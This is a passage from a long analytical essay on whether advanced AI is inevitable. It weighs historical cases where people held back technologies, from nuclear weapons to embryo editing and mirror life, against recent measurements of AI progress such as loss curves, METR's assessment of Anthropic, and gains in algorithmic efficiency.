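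The form an invention takes hardly matters for light bulbs, but it might matter more than anything else for AI, because a system that replaces workers would affect them very differently from one that assists them. Lists of past inventions can't settle which form will win, and Barnett and colleagues base their case for replacement on economics rather than multiple discovery. They argue that replacement will win in the market because a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone. Drago thinks assistants could improve faster because they would have more customers, though he admits he can't guarantee it.

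Vinge's accidental trigger, a parameter tweak by a researcher who doesn't expect much from it, is less likely than AI as a whole to be discovered by several people independently. Inventions with only one inventor often come from an accident or a failed experiment, presumably because nobody else was looking for them. If the transition needed one particular tweak, missing it could delay the transition by decades.

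But there may be many tweaks that could each start a runaway. Suppose there are a hundred, and somebody has a 1 percent chance per year of stumbling on each one. The chance that somebody finds at least one is then 63 percent in the first year and more than 99 percent within five years, although any particular one would probably still be undiscovered.

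## Technologies that were held back, and for how long

People can know how to make something for decades without making it. If competition always forced them to adopt whatever gave an advantage, few technologies would be possible, valuable and still unused. One way to test the claim that advanced AI is inevitable is to look for such technologies and ask how much people gave up by not using them, who decided against them, and how long the decision lasted.

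*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection by the research group AI Impacts, covers what the group calls resisted technological temptations. In these cases, someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held off because of ethical concerns or harm that would fall mainly on other people. The definition excludes technologies that people dropped because they didn't work. The group has investigated three technologies and lists eleven more candidates that it has not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

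| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries, global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | First proposals in 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | US research law of 1974 |

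These estimates cover only the size of the losses. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost of avoiding nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, and its summary of the lessons says only that challenge trials might have saved "many thousands" of lives.

### What stopped them

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the benefit to the world. Governments say they hold back because nobody has done enough research to show that it is safe. But the research is hard to fund because most climate scientists oppose it, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments, partly on the grounds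 that nobody has shown the method to be safe.

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose, instead of waiting for enough of them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. The first COVID vaccine challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. No law forbids the method, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. The obstacle is that an ethics board takes the blame if a volunteer dies, but gets little credit if a vaccine arrives early and no blame if it arrives late.

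Nuclear power shows how a delay can prolong itself. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter rules reduced the number of new American plants, so builders learned less, plants stayed expensive, and utilities had another reason not to order them. AI Impacts blames safety rules for a tenfold rise in construction costs, although economists disagree about how much of the rise is due to regulation.

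Scientists have the most influence while a field is small. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke a long taboo by publishing an essay on geoengineering in a leading climate journal. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The public has more influence once a technology is in use, and people remember disasters for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

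The main reason to doubt all three cases, as AI Impacts admits, is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. AI Impacts can't tell whether the real incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had come a month earlier. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. Competition puts pressure on a company or government only to the extent that it stands to gain or lose, so a technology can be worth trillions to the world without giving any one of them much reason to pursue it.

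### Two broader surveys

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, collected many more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Some are long delays that nobody intended. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases count against the idea that inventions appear as soon as they are possible, but they don't show restraint, since nobody resisted a temptation.

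The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Treaties ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam era.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are held back, because the weapons states built are better known than those they abandoned. People also tend to assume, sometimes correctly, that an abandoned technology would never have worked. A ten-gigaton bomb is a poor test of restraint because it has no obvious target, and Maas concedes that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases. In a few, he finds that real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure was decisive.

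Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues more generally in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people pursue hardly any of the technologies they could, and that small obstacles often hold up valuable ones. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

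Grace also rejects the assumption that economic pressure is always irresistible. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero pressure as infinite, and so count a temporary delay as no delay at all. Holding back doesn't always require a treaty, either. No treaty is needed to stop people eating sand, because hardly anybody wants to. If the people in charge came to believe that a superintelligence would probably kill them, they would have no more reason to build one than to eat sand. This is a good answer to Vinge's picture of frightened governments that race anyway, but only if the fear is widely shared, since even one developer who was confident of a good outcome would still have a reason to build it.

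### Recombinant DNA and edited babies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments, but they still ruled out some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria, and today the technique is routine.

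The full pause lasted about seven months. It worked because few laboratories could do the experiments, those laboratories depended on the same funders, and nobody was yet selling a product. It was a short delay that gave people time to learn, the kind that Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports. But it is poor evidence that people can give up a technology, because Berg and his colleagues never asked anyone to.

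Human cloning has been held back for much longer. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Many countries ban the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, but nobody has credibly produced a human clone there or anywhere else. Ordinary fertility clinics could probably have developed the technique in the 29 years since Dolly was announced, though few people want a clone and most attempts in animals fail.

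Heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a person passes on to descendants, has more obvious uses. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Scientists condemned the experiment as reckless, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison (BioNews, *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*).

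He Jiankui's experiment is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories had the tools to edit embryos by 2018, and nearly all of them judged that it was too early, but the one that disagreed went ahead. The norm against such experiments still survived. Editing a few embryos gave He no lead that others had to match, and it did not make the next experiment easier to excuse. A society can tolerate one offender when harm grows with the number of people who break a rule. AI Impacts points out that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might endanger everyone. If so, an AI ban that only one developer broke would be a failure, even though the same record would be a great success for a ban on embryo editing.

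### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and possession of these weapons worldwide, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and soon afterwards secretly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people and did much of its work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Western governments learned how large the program was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Nearly 190 states now belong to the treaty, which still has no inspectorate.

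The Soviet program is the best evidence for Vinge's prediction that a ban merely lets someone else develop the technology first. The Soviet Union kept up the deception for about two decades, partly because its officials believed the Americans were cheating too. But the program did not force other states to resume their own. The United States had given up its biological weapons before there was a treaty, when they added little to the nuclear weapons it already had to deter an attack. It also had good reason not to develop cheap weapons that poorer countries could copy.

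Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since their military value was enormous and obvious. The first attempt at restraint came in 1939, before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. American physicists began withholding papers the following year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, describes Grace's finding that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success.

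In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. Hatz reports several explanations, including the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty and too much secrecy. According to one study in the review, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the United States would have kept its bombs and expertise while inspectors worked in the Soviet Union.

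Efforts to limit the number of nuclear states went much better. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Public fear of nuclear weapons was already high, partly because of fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when the two superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Today nine states have nuclear weapons. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programs that states undertook or considered, so only about a quarter led to an arsenal that still exists. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

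Many states that held back from building nuclear weapons were protected by the United States or the Soviet Union, and some stopped under pressure. But Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, dropped its weapons program in the 1960s, and Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities instead of racing to build weapons. This restraint is under strain. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so in some places force now supplements the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

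The nuclear record can support either side of the debate. The bomb was built within seven years of the discovery of fission, but in the eighty years since, most countries capable of building one have not done so. The first fact matters more for AI, because advanced AI is inevitable if even one group is bound to build it. The restraint of most countries is relevant to how many groups would have to join an agreement, and how many might later make a mistake.

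### Mirror life

Most molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. A mirror organism would consist of the opposite forms. It might escape viruses and other natural enemies, as well as immune systems, which often recognize microbes by the shapes of their molecules. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating such organisms, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. Some of them had worked toward a mirror cell.

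Nobody has made a mirror organism, and it may take another ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), by David Glickstein and four co-authors at the research organization RAND. The warning about mirror life came unusually early, even compared with the one about recombinant DNA, which came after researchers had already joined genes from different species. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) nevertheless found in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it was proving difficult. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, so researchers have to decide at what point useful chemistry becomes dangerous preparation for mirror life.

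Mirror life is encouraging evidence that scientists can recognize a catastrophic risk in advance, and that some will abandon their own projects because of it. It is much weaker evidence that they could resist a strong temptation, because chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror organism, and nobody has found a way to earn much money or win a war with the organism.

### Where restraint is weakening

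Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its last reactors in 1990. In September 2026 its Senate voted 81 to 51 to allow nuclear power again, though any new reactors are years away, according to an Associated Press report that nuclear-news reposted as *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). In Switzerland, Power Technology's *Switzerland faces critical energy crossroads* (2026) described the ban on new plants as lifted in August, although Euronews' *Switzerland heading towards referendum on new nuclear power plants* (2026) had reported in June that the matter was heading for a popular vote.

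Spain planned to close its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity in 2024, but conservative parties that favor nuclear power won its general election in late November 2026. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) says energy was not the main issue in the election, but connects Europe's wider return to nuclear power to the failure of Germany's plan to rely on Russian gas alongside wind and solar power. Cheap gas had made it easier to give up nuclear power, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023.

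People now discuss **geoengineering**, or deliberate intervention in the climate, far more openly. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit on it in Reykjavik, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as a hesitant coming-out party. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. One reason for the change is that the United Nations now accepts that the world will miss its target of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius.

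In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulfur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. A few balloons cannot cool the Earth, however, and Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. If so, far fewer actors could carry out large-scale geoengineering alone than its low price suggests.

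Governments have not agreed on a position on solar geoengineering. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents research finding that international law weighs against its use. Some American states have banned geoengineering outright, even as the scientific taboo against it weakens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues that conspiracy theories are a bad reason for such bans.

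The pressure to edit human embryos comes from investors. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to study embryo editing. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that both intended to use newer methods than He Jiankui's. Preventive raised $30 million. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, may have been planning trials for 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it could avoid American rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

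Manhattan Genomics closed after about four months, and its co-founder Cathy Tie told WIRED that she would start another company to do some of the same work (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the new company, Origin Genomics, was testing its methods on cells in New York by September 2026. Three scientific and industry societies had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025, and they repeated the call in November in response to the commercial efforts (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). Although none of the entrepreneurs has yet attempted a pregnancy, they now raise money publicly for research toward the same goal that a scientist pursued in secret in 2018 and went to prison for, which is a real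 change.

### Testing the Mechanize rule

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, have a rule that would explain most of this record. They predict that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though delaying or regulating it may still be possible. They add that people can easily restrict a technology when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price. By this rule, nuclear power was easy to give up because people could burn coal and gas instead, while nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

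| Technology | Quick, overwhelming advantage to adopters? | Good substitute? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No | Coal, gas, renewables | Some countries stopped for decades and several are returning |
| Geoengineering | Quick, but others share most of the benefit | None as fast | No large-scale use |
| Challenge trials | Quick, but mostly a public benefit | Ordinary trials, which are slower | Too late to speed up COVID vaccines |
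| Recombinant DNA | Large, over several years | Few | A pause of months, then wide use |
| Cloning and embryo editing | No | Embryo screening for many diseases | No known clones, a few edited children |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Other weapons | Most states abstained, and one superpower cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | An ally's protection, for some | Built quickly, but by few states |
| Mirror life | None known | Ordinary chemistry | Nobody has built it |

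Most rows fit the rule. Europe's return to nuclear power fits particularly well, because support for it grew when gas became scarce. Geoengineering fits less well, since it could begin to cool the Earth within months and nothing else works as fast. AI Impacts estimates that it would benefit a large country by tens of billions of dollars a year or more. But $30 billion is only about 0.1 percent of the American economy, so defenders of the rule can fairly deny that the advantage is overwhelming.

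The failure to use challenge trials is harder to explain. A government that got vaccines a month early could have saved many of its citizens and reopened its economy before its rivals, and no other method was as fast. No large country took this opportunity. A defender of inevitability could reply that a month's lead is not an overwhelming advantage, or that officials doubted the trials would save that much time. Both replies are plausible, but one could have said the same of a technology that people did adopt.

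Nuclear weapons fit the rule only for humanity as a whole. For a single country, the bomb offers a fast and unmatched military advantage, yet most countries that looked into building one gave it up. Barnett and colleagues emphasize that many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them. Nine countries have them, which supports that point, but Kennedy feared there would be many more.

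Their other examples of failed control are the printing press, British textile machinery and encryption software. Catholic monarchs could not censor printing well enough to stop Protestantism. Smugglers took machine designs out of Britain in the early nineteenth century. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. In each case, the authorities were trying to stop an existing technology from spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same aim and has been far more successful.

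Ease of copying explains that difference better than the size of the advantage does, since a nuclear bomb gives a state more power than an encryption program. Anyone can copy software in seconds, and a smuggler can carry a drawing in his pocket, but a country that wants a bomb needs large plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and other countries can often detect them. AI has features of both, because training the most powerful systems takes enormous data centers, but a finished model is a file that somebody could copy or steal.

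Drago complained that nobody could prove the technology tree wrong. The rule has the same weakness unless its defenders state it precisely, because they can describe any technology that people still hold back as merely delayed. They already do this for cloning, saying that one generation tells us little. That is fair, but it also means that cloning can't count as evidence for their side.

A testable version of the rule would name the technology, estimate in advance what an adopter would gain, and set a deadline. Suppose a country could gain 5 percent of its national income within three years by adopting a technology, had no substitute for it, and knew all this. If no country adopted it within thirty years, the rule would be wrong. Geoengineering might become such a test if warming grew much more costly. None of the cases above meets all of these conditions, so the record doesn't refute the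 rule for the technologies that matter most, and it offers little support for the rule beyond the atomic bomb.

### How much the cases can prove

AI Impacts and Maas looked for technologies that people had held back, so their lists cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Thirty successes would be impressive among forty attempts but not among a thousand, and nobody has counted the attempts. Maas argues that people can also undercount successes, because they forget technologies that nobody built.

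It is also hard to distinguish a permanent refusal from a delay that hasn't ended yet. Italy's rejection of nuclear power, for example, looked settled for decades. If the ban on human cloning had a 10 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have had only a 5 percent chance of lasting the 29 years since Dolly. With a 2 percent chance per year, the ban would have had a 56 percent chance of lasting this long, but only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century in total. Three decades without a clone is therefore good evidence that restraint won't collapse soon, but weak evidence that it is permanent.

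The comparison between geoengineering and AI is weakest on financial incentives. A company that sells a better AI system collects much of the benefit itself, whereas nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. AI is also useful in almost every industry, and developers earn money from each improvement. Maas notes that states found it easier to abandon technologies that belonged to one institution, or that needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime. AI fits neither description. The taboo on geoengineering also took hold when hardly anyone had built a career on it, while AI already employs many people who would lose by stopping.

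Visibility might make AI easier to restrain, but only up to a point. A half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognize. Inspectors could find a large data center too, but AI Impacts warns that they might struggle to tell whether it was training a new AI system or updating a search engine.

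## Measurements of AI progress: steady or sudden

A single experiment could more plausibly set off an intelligence explosion if progress often comes in large leaps. Researchers have counted leaps in other technologies, and since 2022 they have argued about whether language models also improve in leaps. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures about their own models that AI companies normally keep secret.

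### Leaps in other technologies

The group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, in a study it finished expanding in 2020. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been growing by 10 meters a year and a new bridge beat it by 300 meters, that would be a 30-year discontinuity. AI Impacts looked for jumps of at least ten years and treated those of more than a hundred years as large.

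The study found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one measure equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and 53 others whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The first atomic bombs are the most extreme case. The Hiroshima bomb released a few thousand times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, while the best chemical explosives of the time released less than twice as much as TNT. The ten also include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the record span in 1931, and a ceramic found in 1987 to superconduct at a far higher temperature than any earlier material.

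AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but it chose many of those trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump. Most of the trends also ran for decades or centuries, so even one with an enormous jump was smooth nearly all the time. Most of the ten events were big, deliberate projects. The engineers of the George Washington Bridge, for example, knew they were building the longest span in the world. The ceramic is closer to Vinge's trigger because a few physicists found it by varying a known recipe, but even they were looking for a better superconductor.

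AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to adopt neural networks. AI Impacts found that AlexNet improved the error rate by less than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, though only two earlier years of contest results were available for comparison. An invention can evidently redirect a field without a large jump in measured performance.

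### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that language models can gain abilities suddenly. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but the score rose suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 training operations.

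Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leaps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 50 percent of the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per symbol it scores 11 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. Skill can therefore rise steadily while the score stays near zero and then shoots up. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

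This was a good reply to the claim that the models themselves change abruptly, but people sometimes care about all-or-nothing scores. If a research project has 100 steps and every step must work, an AI that gets 95 percent of steps right finishes fewer than 1 percent of projects. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent of them, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. A researcher doing routine work could therefore train the first model that makes automated research practical, and be as surprised as the people in Vinge's essay. In real projects, an AI can notice a mistake and try again, so its completion rate would be higher. Anyone who had tracked AI reliability on single steps could also have predicted the change.

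### OpenAI's loss curve

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

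METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, soon found that pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

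Nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as about five years at the old rate. That is roughly half the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts, and the improvement was spread over several models.

The old rate was also unusually low, which makes any recovery look dramatic by comparison. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, and the loss began falling again with GPT-5.3.

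*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw, offers a mundane explanation for the recovery. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it had a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply its accumulated improvements together and use computing power it couldn't use before. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations have to be more convincing. That seems right, because this account relies only on public information about one company's difficulties.

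The bend could also be partly an artifact. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact, but he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is.

Loss and ability also don't always change together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet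 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

### Anthropic's models

For its other major measurement, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

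Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes an analysis METR did using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

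METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. If so, without AI's help, progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

Benchmarks have no natural units, so nobody can show that ten points near the top of the index represent as much progress as ten near the bottom. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on some of the tests.

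A more specific objection to the attribution to AI is that measured progress had already sped up once, in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI can handle, measured by how long they take people. That length used to double every seven months, but among models from 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months. Epoch AI links the earlier speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

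In November 2026, another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, separated the trends by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and neither company sped up a second time. AI assistants weren't yet good enough for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration, so perhaps Anthropic's came from the same change in training, made a year later.

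dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR had rejected a jump with no change of pace afterwards, which is a different explanation.

METR's judgment deserves some weight because it saw evidence that these critics could not see. But no one can tell from the public figures whether the acceleration came from AI's help or from a late improvement in training, and METR's 80 percent is a guess. The evidence for the acceleration itself is stronger, because nearly every version of the analysis finds at least some.

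### What one new method is worth

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He wrote that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A clever idea could not change much if AI improved mainly because companies bought more chips. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. Even so, 10^26 operations would keep about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for a month, not counting the experiments beforehand. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

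*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how fast algorithms improve. It puts models and benchmarks on a common scale and compares how much training compute different models needed to reach the same ability. The compute needed fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a new method that cuts the compute needed sixfold is equivalent to roughly one year of ordinary progress.

| Gain in efficiency from one method | Equivalent progress at sixfold a year |
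|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months |
| 10 times | 15 months |
| 100 times | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.1 years |
| 60 million times | 10 years |

The brain-like learning method that Byrnes expects might be 10,000 times as efficient as today's. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals, and this one would equal only about five, too few for its list of ten-year jumps. But ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, and a gain equal to all the algorithmic progress since then would transform the field if it arrived in a single month. Because the measure makes jumps look smaller in fields that are already moving fast, the rarity of ten-year jumps elsewhere is not much reassurance about AI.

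No known method has by itself made training anything like 10,000 times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while all the published changes to model design together made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, a factor of about 1.9 per year. The improvements to data came in small steps, through a long series of better ways to collect and filter web pages.

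Experiments on small models may miss large gains, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and the published results on other improvements explained less than a factor of 100. When they allowed for some methods helping more as training gets bigger, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from older networks to the transformer. One invention therefore contributed a large share of a decade's progress, but gradually, as companies used it in larger and larger training runs.

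A researcher with little hardware is less likely to trigger a singularity if new methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher with a few chips would measure a gain of 10 percent and might drop the idea.

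Such methods also distort estimates of whether AI could keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 operations and next year's with 3 × 10^25, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The company would report a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. At 10^25 operations, the new methods might give only a 2.5-fold gain, which is the relevant figure when the number of chips is fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably repeat the comparison every few months.

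Reasoning training is the most recent method to change the field. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o and came out eleven months later. Based on METR's figures, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year before their progress sped up. If the two versions of the index are comparable, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress, so o3 came out perhaps half a year earlier than expected at that rate. Not all of the gain came from the new training. Rivals also caught up quickly. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's first reasoning model, lasted only a little over three months.

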